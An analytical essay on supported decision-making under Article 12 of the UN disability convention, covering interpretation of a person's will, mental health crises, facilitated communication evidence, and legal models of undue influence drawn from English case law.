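The Committee's rule is odd because it requires people to interpret something they have been unable to determine. Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’*, traces the phrase to a submission from the Canadian Association for Community Living. The Association had said only that nobody can always interpret a person's will with certainty, but that some interpretations are better than others. Other scholars resolve the puzzle by separating a person's wish about one matter from their wishes overall. A sister may not know what her brother thinks about a particular operation, but she can reason from what she knows about how he has lived and what he has cared about.

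Skowron points out that people do this with everyone. "Do whatever you like" means one thing from a boss who trusts an employee and another from a patient who feels coerced by a nurse, and the listener can tell which only from what they know of the speaker. Skowron concludes that best interpretation is the interpreting people do every day, not a special procedure for when communication breaks down, and that the Committee is asking them to keep including disabled people in it when it becomes difficult. On this view, the standard also covers Luis and Ana.

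### Why "best" does not mean "true"

Skowron thinks that interpreting people changes them, so it is a mistake to judge an interpretation only by how accurately it describes a will the person already has.

In one of his examples, a man asks a friend what he wants to eat, and the friend isn't sure. The man remarks that they haven't had fish for a long time, and the friend decides that fish would be perfect. The friend has just formed a new preference. Saying that he had wanted fish all along without knowing it would credit the other man with discovering a preference that the friend formed himself. Larger commitments can begin in the same way. Someone who stays up all night discussing a possible divorce with a friend may start in real doubt and finish resolved.

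If interpretation can change what people want, accuracy cannot be the only standard for judging it. Skowron imagines a controlling carer who asks "are you really sure that you want to do that?" whenever the person shows some independence, but never when the person relies more on the carer. After enough years, the person may no longer want to be independent, and the carer can truthfully report that the person prefers things as they are. Accuracy is also not enough to identify good support, because two supporters may both report a person's wishes correctly when only one of them has told the person about all the options.

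Skowron would therefore judge an interpretation of someone's will by how the interpreter reached it as well as by whether it is accurate, and he takes his standards from the other rights in the CRPD. A supporter may begin by presuming that someone wants the chance to do paid work, since the treaty protects it, but must give the person an opportunity to reject the presumption. If someone has stopped eating, the supporter may raise the matter and argue about it, but must not conclude, regardless of what the person says and does, that they "really" want to eat.

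Skowron's case against equating "best" with "true" seems right. It also fits the case of the man who answered "blue" when staff offered him two colours of shower gel. He may well have preferred blue, but an accurate record of his answer would still leave out how the question influenced it. Skowron's own proposal is weaker because it depends on people being able to reject what others presume about them. For someone who cannot, those presumptions will determine the outcome, and a list of what everyone supposedly wants is not very different from a view of that person's best interests.

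### A mental health crisis

The Committee requires states to respect people's capacity to make decisions at all times, including in a crisis, and it treats forced psychiatric treatment as a violation of Article 12. Skowron tests his account on such a crisis, using the case of Iris, who has recurrent depression, sometimes with delusions. For several years she has managed it with medication and by asking for help when she feels herself getting worse. This time her brother calls for help. She stopped taking her medication about a week ago, and when the crisis team arrives she says that she wants to die, refuses all help and accuses the nurses of worrying only about their jobs.

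On Szmukler's account, Iris's will is probably to live and her present preference is to die. Skowron reaches a similar result without ranking will and preference. People generally mean what they say, which is a reason to take Iris at her word. But people also generally want to live, and Iris has wished to die before and has usually acted to overcome that wish. The nurses have not finished interpreting her, and there are realistic grounds to think she may change her mind with support. They should try to persuade her rather than treat her refusal as final.

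If Iris will not talk to the nurses and the danger is immediate, Skowron would allow coercion under strict conditions. The law must permit the same force against a person without a disability who seemed to be in the same danger. It must also be realistic to expect either that Iris will later join a free discussion that might change her mind, or that the nurses can later resolve a genuine doubt about what she meant. If her wish is clear and nothing is likely to change it, he finds no basis for coercion. The Committee's General Comment contains no exception like Skowron's.

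Those who want to avoid coercion altogether put much of their hope in planning. Flynn would let people include a "Ulysses clause" in a directive, telling others to override their later objections. They could specify that the directive takes effect when they behave in certain ways or when several trusted supporters agree. This would help Iris only if she had written a directive. For people without one, Michelle Funk and Natalie Drew of the World Health Organization advise waiting if life is not at risk and, in an emergency, interpreting the person's wishes from whatever information is available. They accept that this interpretation will sometimes be wrong.

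Some people who have been through involuntary treatment support it. Sunkel reports that when the South African Federation for Mental Health consulted people who had experienced involuntary hospitalisation, 71 per cent of participants favoured involuntary treatment. They felt it had protected them when they could not control their actions. They also thought force would mostly have been unnecessary if someone had consulted them first, and one described being "tied down like a dog". A consultation like this can't establish how common either view is, but it makes it hard to claim that service users as a group reject compulsion.

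### A coma

A person in a coma expresses no preference, but if they have left a directive or somebody knows them well, an interpreter can still work out what they would probably want. Skowron's point that interpretation changes people has little force here, since the person cannot respond. But he also argues that an interpreter who claims a man would refuse surgery if he could speak is describing an imaginary situation, and has to decide which features of it matter. She could imagine him as he was last month, or as someone who has had time to get used to the injury. She cannot choose between these using facts about him alone, without some view about what is important.

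Suppose an ambulance brings in an unconscious stranger with no papers, and nobody who knows him comes forward. There is no evidence of his will to interpret. Szmukler mentions a proposal that decisions in such cases should follow the person's human rights. For simple matters, Donnelly would presume that the stranger, like most people, wants to be warm, comfortable and well nourished. For difficult decisions, she thinks the best interpretation standard fails because it requires people to claim knowledge they cannot have. Pretending to have that knowledge hides the fact that someone is exercising power over a person who cannot object.

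She is surely right about the stranger. His doctors are deciding for him, and describing their decision as an interpretation of his will adds nothing. The standard is more useful for a patient with a family, because it requires the doctors to find out what he valued.

### A person whom few others understand

The Committee holds that how a person communicates must never be a barrier to support, even if very few people can understand it. Those few are usually relatives and long-standing carers, and even they may not understand much. Donnelly quotes the philosopher Eva Kittay on her daughter Sesha, who has profound impairments. When Sesha is ill, neither her mother nor Peggy, who has cared for her for many years, can tell what hurts. If they cannot reliably tell that, they have little basis for claiming to know what Sesha thinks of an operation.

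Donnelly takes this as evidence that even loving interpreters reach a point where they do not know. Skowron instead argues that it would be strange to make accuracy the only standard for interpreting people with severe communication difficulties, because they are the least able to correct a false presumption and interpretations of them are therefore the least likely to be accurate. He would still want Sesha to have chances to express herself and change her mind, even if some attempts fail.

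The two agree more about another of Skowron's examples. Gary has a severe learning disability and has been terrified of hospitals since a traumatic experience in childhood. He probably has pneumonia, which only a hospital can confirm and treat. He enjoys his life and wants to live, but he also wants to stay away from hospitals. Even with every practicable support, he may be unable to resolve this conflict, and someone else may have to. Skowron insists that whoever does so must admit that the choice is theirs and must not present it as what Gary "authentically" wants.

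### Facilitated communication

When only one person understands someone, nobody else can easily check the interpretation. Facilitated communication shows how serious this problem can be. In the original method, a facilitator applies pressure to an autistic person's hand or arm while the person types or points to letters. In newer versions, which practitioners market as the rapid prompting method or Spelling to Communicate, the facilitator holds a letter board or tablet and prompts the person with words or gestures. Supporters believe these methods reveal hidden abilities in people who may speak only a few words. In April 2026, a book credited to an autistic man whose mother helps him use a letter board became a *New York Times* bestseller, according to The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*.

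Researchers can use a message-passing test to check whether the messages come from the user or the facilitator. They show the user a picture that the facilitator cannot see and ask the user to spell what it is. They can also show the two people different pictures. If the user sees a key, the facilitator sees a cup, and the pair spell "cup", the word came from the facilitator.

The original method failed these tests in the 1990s. According to The Transmitter's *Rapid prompting method*, the results showed that facilitators almost always control the messages. A systematic review, *Facilitated communication and authorship*, excluded anecdotes and descriptive studies and found unequivocal experimental evidence that the facilitators wrote the messages. *Systematic Review of Facilitated Communication 2014–2018 Finds No New Evidence* (Hemsley and Bryant, 2018) covered 18 more recent studies, none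 of which showed that a disabled person was the author. In *A Number of Organizations Caution Against Use of FC and RPM*, the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association advises against treating such messages as the disabled person's communication and cites extensive evidence of harm.

These results do not automatically carry over to the newer methods, in which the facilitator need not touch the user, and tests of those methods are lacking. In 2017 the communication researcher Ralf Schlosser and his colleagues found 108 studies that mentioned the rapid prompting method, none of which had used message passing to check who the author was. In *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate* (2026), Schlosser, Howard and colleagues found 5,856 studies that mentioned the method or its variants, and again none tested authorship adequately. They recommend that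 people stop using these methods until independent studies have validated them. One message-passing study, of a mother and her minimally verbal son, found no evidence of authentic communication. The journal that had planned to publish it never did, because the mother withdrew her consent when she thought readers could identify her.

Vikram Jaswal, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, told The Transmitter that the review's criteria were too narrow because they left out eye-tracking and analyses of movement and writing style. He argues that his 2020 eye-tracking study demonstrates that letter-board users were spelling their own thoughts. Other advocates object that message-passing tests are unethical and make users anxious, and therefore more likely to fail.

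Anxiety could explain why someone spells nothing or gets the answer wrong, but not why they would spell the name of a picture that only the facilitator had seen. Eye-tracking is better evidence than anecdote, but a facilitator who knows the answer may be giving cues without realising it. The surest way to rule this out is to keep the answer from the facilitator. David Amaral, a psychiatry professor who edits a journal in the field, thinks that some autistic people may benefit, particularly those who go on to spell independently. He would use message passing along with other methods to identify them. This seems fair to both sides, since anyone who passes has an excellent claim to be heard. Families need not wait for the results, because evidence-based communication aids already help minimally speaking autistic people effectively, as Schlosser and Prabhu (2024) note in *Interrogating Neurotypical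 Bias in Facilitated Communication, Rapid Prompting Method*.

When a facilitator is the author, substitution has happened without anyone deciding on it. No court has removed the person's legal capacity, and the facilitator may sincerely believe they are only helping. Asking the person whether a reading is right, the usual way to correct a misreading, doesn't work because the answer comes through the same facilitator.

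### Whether support can replace guardianship

Under the Committee's demand for abolition, a state that develops support but keeps guardianship alongside it does not comply with Article 12. The Committee's 2018 corrigendum made the demand stricter by changing "and" to "or", but this also creates a difficulty for the Committee's own fallback. Suppose a court appoints a woman to interpret the will of her uncle, who is in a coma. However scrupulously she does so, she is working within a substitute decision-making regime if the same law would have let the court appoint her against his will.

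Part of the case for abolition is practical. Funk and Drew argue that many recent mental health laws allow coercion only in "exceptional" circumstances, but that these limits have failed even where the rules are stringent. If they are right, coercion allowed only as a last resort will soon be used more widely. Peter Bartlett, a law professor at the University of Nottingham, adds that critics should propose something better than the approaches that have failed disabled people.

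By Donnelly's count in 2016, 32 of the 159 countries and regional bodies that had ratified the treaty had attached declarations or reservations. That figure covers the whole treaty, but Funk and Drew Bold (2020), in *WHO's QualityRights Initiative*, confirm that several of these statements reflect concerns about Article 12 and the right to liberty in Article 14. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum writes in *World Psychiatry* that other states have reported that they comply when they clearly do not. The Committee's interpretations are authoritative but not legally binding, and other international bodies have departed from them. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights upheld Finland's refusal to let a man with an intellectual disability live where he wanted, on the ground that he could not adequately understand what the decision involved.

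The World Psychiatric Association's *WPA Position Statement on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2017) calls the Committee's view unconvincing. Appelbaum argues that Article 12 should be amended and that, until it is, governments should ignore it where it prevents them from protecting people who cannot protect themselves.

Other critics want to keep most of the Committee's aims. In *Mental health law and the UN Convention on the rights of persons*, Szmukler, Daw and Callard (2014) would allow involuntary treatment only when support has failed and the person's ability to make the decision is impaired. This rule would apply whatever the cause of the impairment, whether a head injury or psychosis. Whoever decides would have to give effect to the patient's own values, and they argue that such a decision is, in an important sense, not a substituted one. The Committee's corrected definition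 leaves little room for this argument, because under it, overriding even one refusal removes the person's legal capacity for that decision.

The proposal also relies on assessing people's decision-making ability, and the two sides disagree about how objective such assessments are. Szmukler cites research in which independent assessors agreed very closely. Flynn cites psychological studies in which people made up reasons for their choices only when asked, which suggests that people who can tell a convincing story do better on capacity tests. Both findings could be correct, because assessors can agree about who gives a good explanation without having measured how anyone actually decided.

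Donnelly openly defends substitution in a restricted number of situations and with rigorous oversight. She argues that respect for autonomy is a reason to follow a decision only if the person made it under conditions that allow autonomy. Support will sometimes fail to provide those conditions, because it is poor or because a decision cannot wait for a relationship of trust to develop. She also argues from dignity that leaving someone alone may be a form of indifference if they are living in extreme self-neglect and refuse every offer of help. She would still change English law to give people's wishes greater weight and drop the term "best interests".

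Szmukler and the Committee disagree less than their language suggests. Bartlett observes that in hard cases both would look for the closest approximation to the person's will and preferences. For a patient in a coma, they differ mainly over what to call the decision. They differ in substance over someone like Iris, who is conscious and refusing treatment. The Committee would forbid the nurses to treat her by force, while Szmukler would sometimes allow it.

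## When a supporter's influence becomes undue

A supporter, like the controlling carer Skowron describes, can report someone's wishes accurately after spending years shaping them. Article 12 requires safeguards that keep support free of undue influence, but the treaty does not define the term. Some strong influence is plainly acceptable. Saks thought her father was right when he talked her into signing herself into hospital, and a definition has to distinguish his influence from the carer's.

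### The Committee's definition

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities states in paragraph 22 of General Comment No. 1 that undue influence occurs where the interaction between supporter and supported person includes signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation. The Committee adds in the same paragraph that protection against undue influence must respect the person's right to take risks and make mistakes.

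The list is easy to use. A social worker who sees a man flinch whenever his brother speaks knows what to write down. The list also gives officials little excuse to overturn a decision just because they think it foolish. But a supporter can take over someone's decisions without doing anything on the list. A mother who has picked her son's clothes, meals and friends for thirty years may never have frightened or deceived him, yet he may be unable to form a view until he has heard hers.

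Craigie (2021), in *Conceptualising ‘Undue Influence’ in Decision-Making Support for People with Mental Disabilities*, calls the Committee's definition a "modes of influence" model because it depends entirely on how the supporter behaves. The listed behaviour usually wrongs the person and often harms them, but it can wrong them without harming them. In the film *The Farewell*, a family arguably does this by hiding a grandmother's terminal cancer from her to spare her distress. A supporter who deceived someone in this way would meet the Committee's definition of undue influence.

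Craigie compares the Committee's model with five others, most of them from the law of England and Wales, and considers which would suit supported decision-making.

### The overborne will

In *Hall v Hall* (1868), an English jury had to decide whether an undoubtedly sane man had made his will freely or had been pressed into it by his wife. The judge, Sir James Wilde, told the jury that relatives may persuade a testator and appeal to his affection, gratitude or pity. They may not "overpower the volition without convincing the judgment", for example by pestering him until he gives in for the sake of peace. Wilde said that a testator "may be led but not driven". The jury found against the will, a verdict that the Pall Mall Gazette's *Undue Influence* described as holding that a nagging wife was an undue influence.

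This test depends on how the influence affects the person's will, so a mild conversation might count as undue influence and a threat does not automatically count. In a 2007 case about Winifred Edwards's will, the judge repeated an older remark that merely talking to a feeble, sick testator may tire their brain so much that they will do anything for quiet. According to Maitland Chambers' *In the matter of the estate of Winifred Victoria Edwards*, one of Edwards's sons had turned her against the beneficiaries of her earlier will by making untrue accusations.

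The Court of Appeal's *Re T* (1992) shows how hard the test can be to apply. T, a woman of about twenty, was 34 weeks pregnant and in hospital with pneumonia after a road accident. She was in severe pain and taking pethidine, a narcotic. Her mother was a fervent Jehovah's Witness, but T no longer considered herself one. Twice, soon after being alone with her mother, T said she did not want a blood transfusion, though nobody had proposed one. She asked whether the doctors could use something else, such as sugar solutions, and a doctor reassured her. Then she signed a refusal form that nobody had explained to her. Her baby was stillborn, T became critically ill, and her father and boyfriend asked a court to let the hospital give her blood.

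The trial judge accepted that T had refused under her mother's influence, but found that the mother had not "sapped her will", so T had still decided for herself. He still allowed the transfusion, because staff had given T false reassurance and she had never said that she would refuse blood even if she would die without it. On appeal, Lord Donaldson agreed with the result, but also thought there was abundant evidence for finding that the mother's influence had invalidated the refusal. Neither judge knew what the mother had said, because T was unconscious and her mother never gave evidence.

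Lord Donaldson told doctors in such cases to ask whether the patient really means what she says, or is saying it for a quiet life, to satisfy someone else, or because she can no longer think for herself. Tiredness, pain and depression make it harder for people to resist pressure. Parents and spouses may have more influence than other people, and religious arguments can be especially compelling. But the strength of the persuasion does not matter as long as the patient's decision remains independent.

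Judges also apply the test more or less strictly depending on what is at stake. Lord Donaldson held that, with T's life in danger, doubts should be resolved in favour of preserving life. Craigie contrasts this with the case of Mrs U, whose husband had agreed that she could use his frozen sperm after his death. He withdrew his consent at their fertility clinic's request and died suddenly soon afterwards. Mrs U argued that the clinic had unduly influenced him, but she lost. The Court of Appeal said that because consent is so important in fertility treatment, judges should be slow to find undue influence.

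This model is attractive for supported decision-making because it covers the loving mother who has never threatened anyone and fits the CRPD's concern with the person's will. Craigie worries that someone assessing a supported person may treat the disability itself as proof of a weak will and not look closely at what the supporter did. Craigie also worries that the model allows a great deal of pressure, provided the person ends up convinced. A supporter whom someone has trusted for thirty years may be able to convince them of nearly anything.

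### The presumption of influence

People who complain of undue influence normally have to prove it, which is hard if the pressure took place at home without witnesses. In disputes over contracts, gifts and property, English courts can therefore infer it from the circumstances. (They do not do this for wills, where the person challenging the will must prove undue influence.)

The leading authority is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), in which the House of Lords decided eight appeals together. Each began when a wife put up her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his company. In seven, the bank tried to take possession of the home, and the wife argued that her husband had obtained her signature through undue influence.

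To raise the presumption, the person complaining must show that they placed trust and confidence in the other party, or that the other party had gained ascendancy over them. They don't have to prove this in some relationships, because judges assume that a parent has influence over a child, a solicitor over a client and a doctor over a patient, and will hear no evidence to the contrary. Marriage is not one of these relationships, because there is nothing strange about a wife giving her husband a large benefit.

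Influence alone is no reason for suspicion. Lord Nicholls, who gave the main opinion in *Etridge*, said it would be absurd to presume that every birthday present from a child to a parent resulted from undue influence. The transaction must also call for an explanation, meaning that ordinary motives such as friendship, family ties and charity do not readily account for it. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), which he relied on, the donor had given away almost all her property. The greater the disadvantage to the person, the more convincing the explanation has to be.

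Once the person has established both points, the court will infer undue influence unless the other side produces evidence against it, usually that the person had independent advice, typically from a solicitor. The court in *Hammond v Osborn and Another* called such advice "usually the crucial evidence", but it is not always enough. Lord Nicholls pointed out that someone may fully understand what she is giving away and still be acting under another person's influence, so the court has to decide whether the advice freed her from that influence.

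He illustrated the presumption with *Bainbrigge v Browne*, an 1881 case in which an impoverished father had persuaded his children to pledge property they were due to inherit as security for his mortgage debts. There was no direct evidence that the father had put undue pressure on them. But none of the children was entirely free of his control or seemed to know about business, and he did not come to court to explain himself, so the children won.

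Craigie argues that supporters would meet the requirement of trust almost by definition, because the supported person relies on them. The rule could then work well against supporters who profit from the role. If a supporter bought the supported person's car for half its value, he would have to justify the sale, and she would not have to prove what he had said to her in private.

The outcome would then depend largely on which decisions call for an explanation. English courts usually look for a disadvantage to the person, so a supporter who pressed people into prudent choices would escape scrutiny, while risky choices would attract suspicion even if nobody had pressed for them. Nobody would question Ana's decision to put her wages in a savings account, but if she lent them to a friend after talking it over with Luis, someone might want proof that a solicitor had advised her, which is hard to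 reconcile with a right to make mistakes.

Craigie concludes that the model would need a different account of when a supported decision calls for an explanation. One possibility is to compare the decision with the person's own history. Suppose a man has said for ten years that he wants to live by the sea, but then, with his sister's support, he rents a flat next door to hers. That change needs explaining even if the rent is a bargain. By this test, a bet would not need explaining if the person has always enjoyed betting.

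### Influence as a loss of mental capacity

In *A Local Authority v A & Anor* (2010), known as *Re A*, a Court of Protection judge treated undue influence as a form of mental incapacity. Mrs A was 29 and had a learning disability, and social services had removed two children from her at birth. She stopped having contraceptive injections around the time she married Mr A, who also had a learning disability. He kept social workers out of the house and objected to their seeing her at college. Mrs A told a member of the college staff that her husband wanted a baby and she did not, and asked whether he would notice if she had a coil fitted. In court, with her husband out of the room, she told the judge how much she wanted a baby.

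The local authority argued that Mrs A lacked capacity to decide about contraception because she could not imagine what looking after a child would involve. The judge rejected this test as a step towards "social engineering". He found that she understood the medical facts well enough, but the Mental Capacity Act also requires a person to be able to use or weigh what they understand. Craigie reports that the judge concluded she could not do this because of the "coercive pressure" on her, and therefore lacked capacity. Solicitors Journal's *Judge slams local authority for "social engineering"* reports that he did not order forced contraception and said he could not see how force could be acceptable on these facts.

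A court that connects influence with capacity has to look closely at which abilities the pressure has affected. In another case Craigie discusses, a young man with cerebral palsy had to decide about residential rehabilitation, which his mother strongly opposed. She said, "we are one opinion". An expert thought that the relationship impaired his ability to imagine living separately from her, and so to weigh the decision. The court found that he lacked capacity because of his brain injury, and avoided deciding whether this kind of influence can remove capacity.

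The model has serious disadvantages for supported decision-making. It uses the functional test that the Committee rejects, and it locates the problem in the mind of the person under pressure rather than between two people. It also lets a husband's bullying deprive his wife of the legal power to decide if she has an impairment, because under the Act someone else can make a decision in the best interests of a person who lacks capacity for it. This is perverse, since a wife with no impairment would keep that power however badly he bullied her.

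### Vulnerable adults

English judges can also use an older power, the High Court's inherent jurisdiction, to protect adults whom the Mental Capacity Act does not cover. For example, they can use it to protect a "vulnerable adult" whose will someone else has overborne. Craigie counts this as a separate model because the court intervenes on the basis of the person's vulnerability.

The hardest case is the High Court's *Southend-On-Sea Borough Council v Meyers* (2019). Douglas Meyers was a blind naval veteran, nearly 98, who lived in his bungalow with a son who used drugs and frightened carers away. In September 2018, after Meyers had rung an emergency line 15 times in a day, council staff found him dehydrated and hallucinating, with no mattress, heating or hot water. He recovered in a care home and then wanted to return to live with his son. He had promised his late wife to look after the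 son. He understood the state of the bungalow and the danger his son posed, and said he would rather die because of his son than live without him.

Everyone agreed that Meyers had mental capacity to decide where to live. The social worker who knew the case was certain that the son was no longer unduly influencing his father, if he ever had been. The judge, Mr Justice Hayden, saw no evidence that the son had forced his father to do anything. But he found that the son's influence worked through his father's sense of duty, guilt and love, and called it "malign in its effect if not in its intention". He forbade Meyers to live with his son anywhere, but allowed him to return to the bungalow if the son moved out. He also told the council to find out whether a court could remove the son.

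This reasoning relies heavily on the danger Meyers faced. The judge could not easily reconcile Meyers's willingness to risk his life with his evident enjoyment of it, and concluded that his relationship with his son must be preventing a "truly informed decision". But Meyers could explain his choice, and a promise to his dying wife is an ordinary motive. If love and guilt show that a parent's decision isn't his own, many decisions parents make about their adult children are suspect. If he had taken the same risk by sailing alone at 97, nobody would have looked for a son's influence.

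Later that year another High Court judge kept the power within narrower limits. In *London Borough of Croydon v KR & Anor* (2019), a council sought an injunction to stop a 59-year-old man with a severe brain injury from living with his wife. The council dropped the application after its own social workers testified, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court judge rejects application by council under inherent jurisdiction*. Mrs Justice Lieven gave judgment anyway, calling *Meyers* "truly exceptional" and holding that physical disability and complex family relationships alone do not justify intervention, as 39 Essex Chambers' *Judgment of Lieven J emphasises proper limits of the inherent jurisdiction* (2019) explains.

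Judges have refused to define who is vulnerable. An influential description from 2005 includes anyone who is deaf or blind, although Hayden insisted that Meyers's blindness was not what made him vulnerable. Craigie doubts that the concept of vulnerability adds anything useful. A court applying the overborne will test can already consider illness, exhaustion and the closeness of the relationship without first classifying people as vulnerable, a category that disabled people fall into more easily.

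### Discursive control

Craigie builds the sixth model from the Code of Practice for the Mental Capacity Act, which says that people helping someone make a decision should not use "undue pressure". The Code cites *Re T* and *Etridge* but goes further than either. It lists "seeking to influence the person's decision" as an example of inappropriate behaviour, which would rule out nearly all support if taken literally.

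Craigie narrows this by adapting the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom. Support becomes undue influence when it limits the person's ability to respond to features the options already had, or to discuss those features with the supporter. By this test, Saks's father did not exert undue influence, because the likely effect on her applications to the bar existed whether or not he mentioned it. Had he threatened to stop paying her rent unless she signed, he would have added a new consideration to the choice. Threats, incentives and emotional leverage count as undue influence for this reason. Aggression counts because it shuts down the conversation, and it may also stop the person thinking freely in private.

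Influence can be undue even if the supporter means no harm and the person is not ill, incapable or worse off. The model also seems to cover influence that does not change the person's will. If Luis leaves a leaflet at the bank instead of bringing it to Ana, she cannot respond to the account it describes. The staff who asked a man which shower gel he wanted made it harder for him to consider not showering.

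Its weakness is that it might cover too much. Craigie suggests that even "If I were you..." can constrain the conversation if the person has not asked for advice, which makes Luis's unprompted remark about the monthly fee questionable. It is also hard to separate existing considerations from added ones when the supporter's own feelings are among the consequences. If a mother tells her son that she will be lonely if he moves to another city, she gives him relevant information but also puts pressure on him. The better question may be whether he can still discuss the move with her afterwards.

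### Whether supporters should be neutral

Craigie compares guidance from two disability organisations that disagree about how much influence a good supporter should have. Scope, in the Australian state of Victoria, tells direct support workers to be neutral. They should not steer someone towards a decision because of their own beliefs or because it is what they would choose, and a worker who can't avoid influencing the person should find someone else to help with that decision. People First, an advocacy organisation in Scotland, says that good support "will challenge the individual", though it must never take away their right to decide.

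Craigie traces disagreements like this to different views of why legal capacity matters. If it matters because it stops other people interfering, a supporter should explain the options and see that others act on the person's answer. If it matters because decisions express who someone is, a supporter may also need to question the person, build their confidence or help them imagine the consequences. Most people expect this second kind of help from their friends. Someone who asked a friend about taking out a loan would feel let down if the friend only read out the terms and posted the form. But supporters could easily continue the old paternalism toward disabled people and call it "challenging" them.

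The two positions are closer than they look, because a supporter can challenge someone without taking sides. The carer Skowron describes did damage by asking "are you really sure?" only when the person showed some independence. A supporter who questions both options equally hard challenges the person as People First recommends, without steering them in the way Scope forbids. No supporter will do this perfectly, given Kohn's point about supporters' values.

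A decision can also remain legally valid when the supporter wasn't neutral. Craigie cites Ryan Morgan and James Devenney, who found a similar gap in medicine, where guidance forbids professionals to put any pressure on patients but consent can be legally valid despite a good deal of it. Morgan and Devenney regard the gap as a problem, but it seems useful for supported decision-making, because an overbearing supporter may need training or replacing while the lease the person signed can remain valid.

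### The tattoo case

Craigie discusses an example from the Mental Welfare Commission for Scotland's guide to supported decision-making. A group of tattoo enthusiasts befriend a young woman with a mild learning disability. They urge her to get a tattoo, and a tattoo artist connected with the group persuades her to have several large ones. The cost will make it hard for her to pay her bills. The group have told her that she can stay with them only if she gets the tattoos.

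Craigie treats the main concern as manipulation, which is on the Committee's list. The other verdicts below are what the tests seem to imply.

| Model | What matters in this case | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Modes of influence | The group threatened to drop her | Undue |
| Overborne will | Whether she came to want the tattoos or only gave in | Depends on her reasons |
| Inference from the situation | Whether she trusted or depended on the group or the artist, since the cost already calls for an explanation | Undue if she did, unless there is good evidence to the contrary |
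| Incapacity | Whether the pressure left her unable to weigh the cost | Probably not undue |
| Will and vulnerability | Whether she is a vulnerable adult whose will gave way | Probably no intervention |
| Discursive control | The threat added a new consideration to the choice | Undue |

The models diverge further if the facts change slightly. Suppose she loves the designs and would have had them done anyway. Her will is then her own, but the group still threatened her, so the influence is still undue under the Committee's definition and under discursive control. Now suppose nobody mentions leaving the group, but everyone in it has tattoos and she concludes that she needs them to stay. Nobody has threatened her or added anything to her options. A court could still find that she acted only to satisfy other people, although many teenagers buy clothes for the same reason.

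If she had no learning disability, four of the verdicts would stay the same, but the incapacity model would no longer apply and the vulnerability model would be harder to use. Craigie doubts that either of those two models suits supported decision-making and finds the Committee's definition too narrow. That leaves the overborne will, the inference from the situation and discursive control as possible fits.

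The Commission's remedy is to make sure the woman has heard all the options, with their benefits and disadvantages, and has time and a suitable place to think. That would help if she had misunderstood the price, but more information about tattoos will not help much if she knows the price and is afraid of losing her only friends. A supporter could do more by helping her find out whether the group mean what they say, or by helping her meet other people.

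### Well-meant pressure and the power to undo decisions

If most supporters mean well, much of the worrying influence will come from people who want the best for the person they support. Craigie imagines relatives who encourage someone to accept an arranged marriage, end a romance or agree to sterilisation. Such pressure can still do harm when it is applied in good faith. In Lord Donaldson's view, T's mother would have thought her daughter's salvation far more important than a longer life.

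Pressure towards a good outcome is harder to judge. Suppose a woman supports her brother in managing his money and nags him every evening until he moves his savings out of a risky fund. He wants to keep them there but gives in to get some peace. Wilde described this kind of pressure to the jury in 1868, so the influence is undue on the overborne will test. It is probably undue on the discursive control test too, since her nagging has replaced any discussion of the fund. The Committee's definition does not clearly cover it, and a court looking for a disadvantageous transaction would find nothing that needed explaining. A law that ignored such cases would let supporters politely push people into whatever served their best interests.

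Yet undoing the decision would help the brother little. His savings would go back into the fund, but his sister would start again the next evening. A way to limit her role or replace her would help him more.

Undoing decisions can also hurt people who were never under anyone's control. A 2008 law in Alberta, Canada, lets other people refuse to recognise a decision made with a supporter's help if they have reasonable grounds to believe the supporter used undue influence. Craigie knew of no case that had explored what the term means there. If it meant any unrequested opinion, a clerk who overheard Luis complain about the monthly fee could turn Ana away, but would still open an account for a customer whose husband had said the same thing. Craigie raises the objection that discursive control might make supported decisions too easy to void, and leaves it for policymakers to settle. In Craigie's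 view, they must decide, among other things, whether the supporter or the state is the greater threat to the person's freedom.

The danger of a broad test depends largely on who can use it. In *Etridge* and *Bainbrigge*, the people who said they had been under undue influence were asking the courts to release them from a bargain. Mrs A and Mr Meyers, by contrast, were defending their decisions. One judge found that Mrs A lacked the capacity to make hers, and another stopped Mr Meyers from carrying out his. A broad test is much less dangerous if only the supported person can invoke it, but the people most under someone's influence are the least likely to complain.

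One compromise would let supported people undo their own decisions on broad grounds, but let outsiders challenge a decision only by pointing to conduct on the Committee's list. This would make it harder for outsiders to intervene in cases like *Re T*. Nobody could show that T's mother had threatened or deceived her, so the doctors could have given T blood only on some other ground, such as the false reassurance she had received from hospital staff.

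## Legal safeguards on supporters

A court can set aside a decision made under undue influence, but by then the money may be gone or the surgery done. Laws on supported decision-making therefore also limit in advance who can be a supporter, what supporters can do and how long their authority lasts. Article 12(4) of the CRPD requires such safeguards, but they vary widely between countries.

### Article 12(4), clause by clause

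Article 12(4) covers every measure relating to the exercise of legal capacity, so it applies to signed support agreements as well as court orders. It requires states to provide "appropriate and effective safeguards to prevent abuse". General Comment No. 1, by the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, says the primary purpose of these safeguards is to ensure respect for the person's rights, will and preferences, so a rule that kept a woman safe by ignoring what she wanted would fail at that purpose. The Committee treats protection from abuse as a means to this end and says the protection should be equal to what other people get.

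The next clause lists rights, will and preferences without ranking them, although they can conflict. Suppose a woman wants to go on living with a nephew who helps with her bills but keeps part of her pension. Her will is to stay, but she also has a right to be free from exploitation. A safeguard that stopped the theft without changing her living arrangements would respect both her will and her right. No safeguard could respect both if the nephew would throw her out once he lost the money.

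Measures must also be free of conflict of interest and undue influence. A conflict of interest arises from the supporter's position. A brother who will inherit his sister's house has one when he helps her decide whether to sell it to pay for care, even if his advice is scrupulous. Read strictly, the clause would exclude many close relatives, who are often the only people willing to help. British Columbia's *Representation Agreement Act* (1996) avoids this by providing that supporters do not have a conflict of interest merely because they may inherit from the person. This is practical, but it allows the brother to advise on the sale.

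Measures must be proportional and tailored to the person's circumstances, apply for the shortest time possible, and undergo regular review by a competent, independent and impartial authority or court. The safeguards themselves must be proportional to how far the measure affects the person's rights and interests. Help with selling a house might therefore need a good deal of oversight, while help with a bus timetable would need none.

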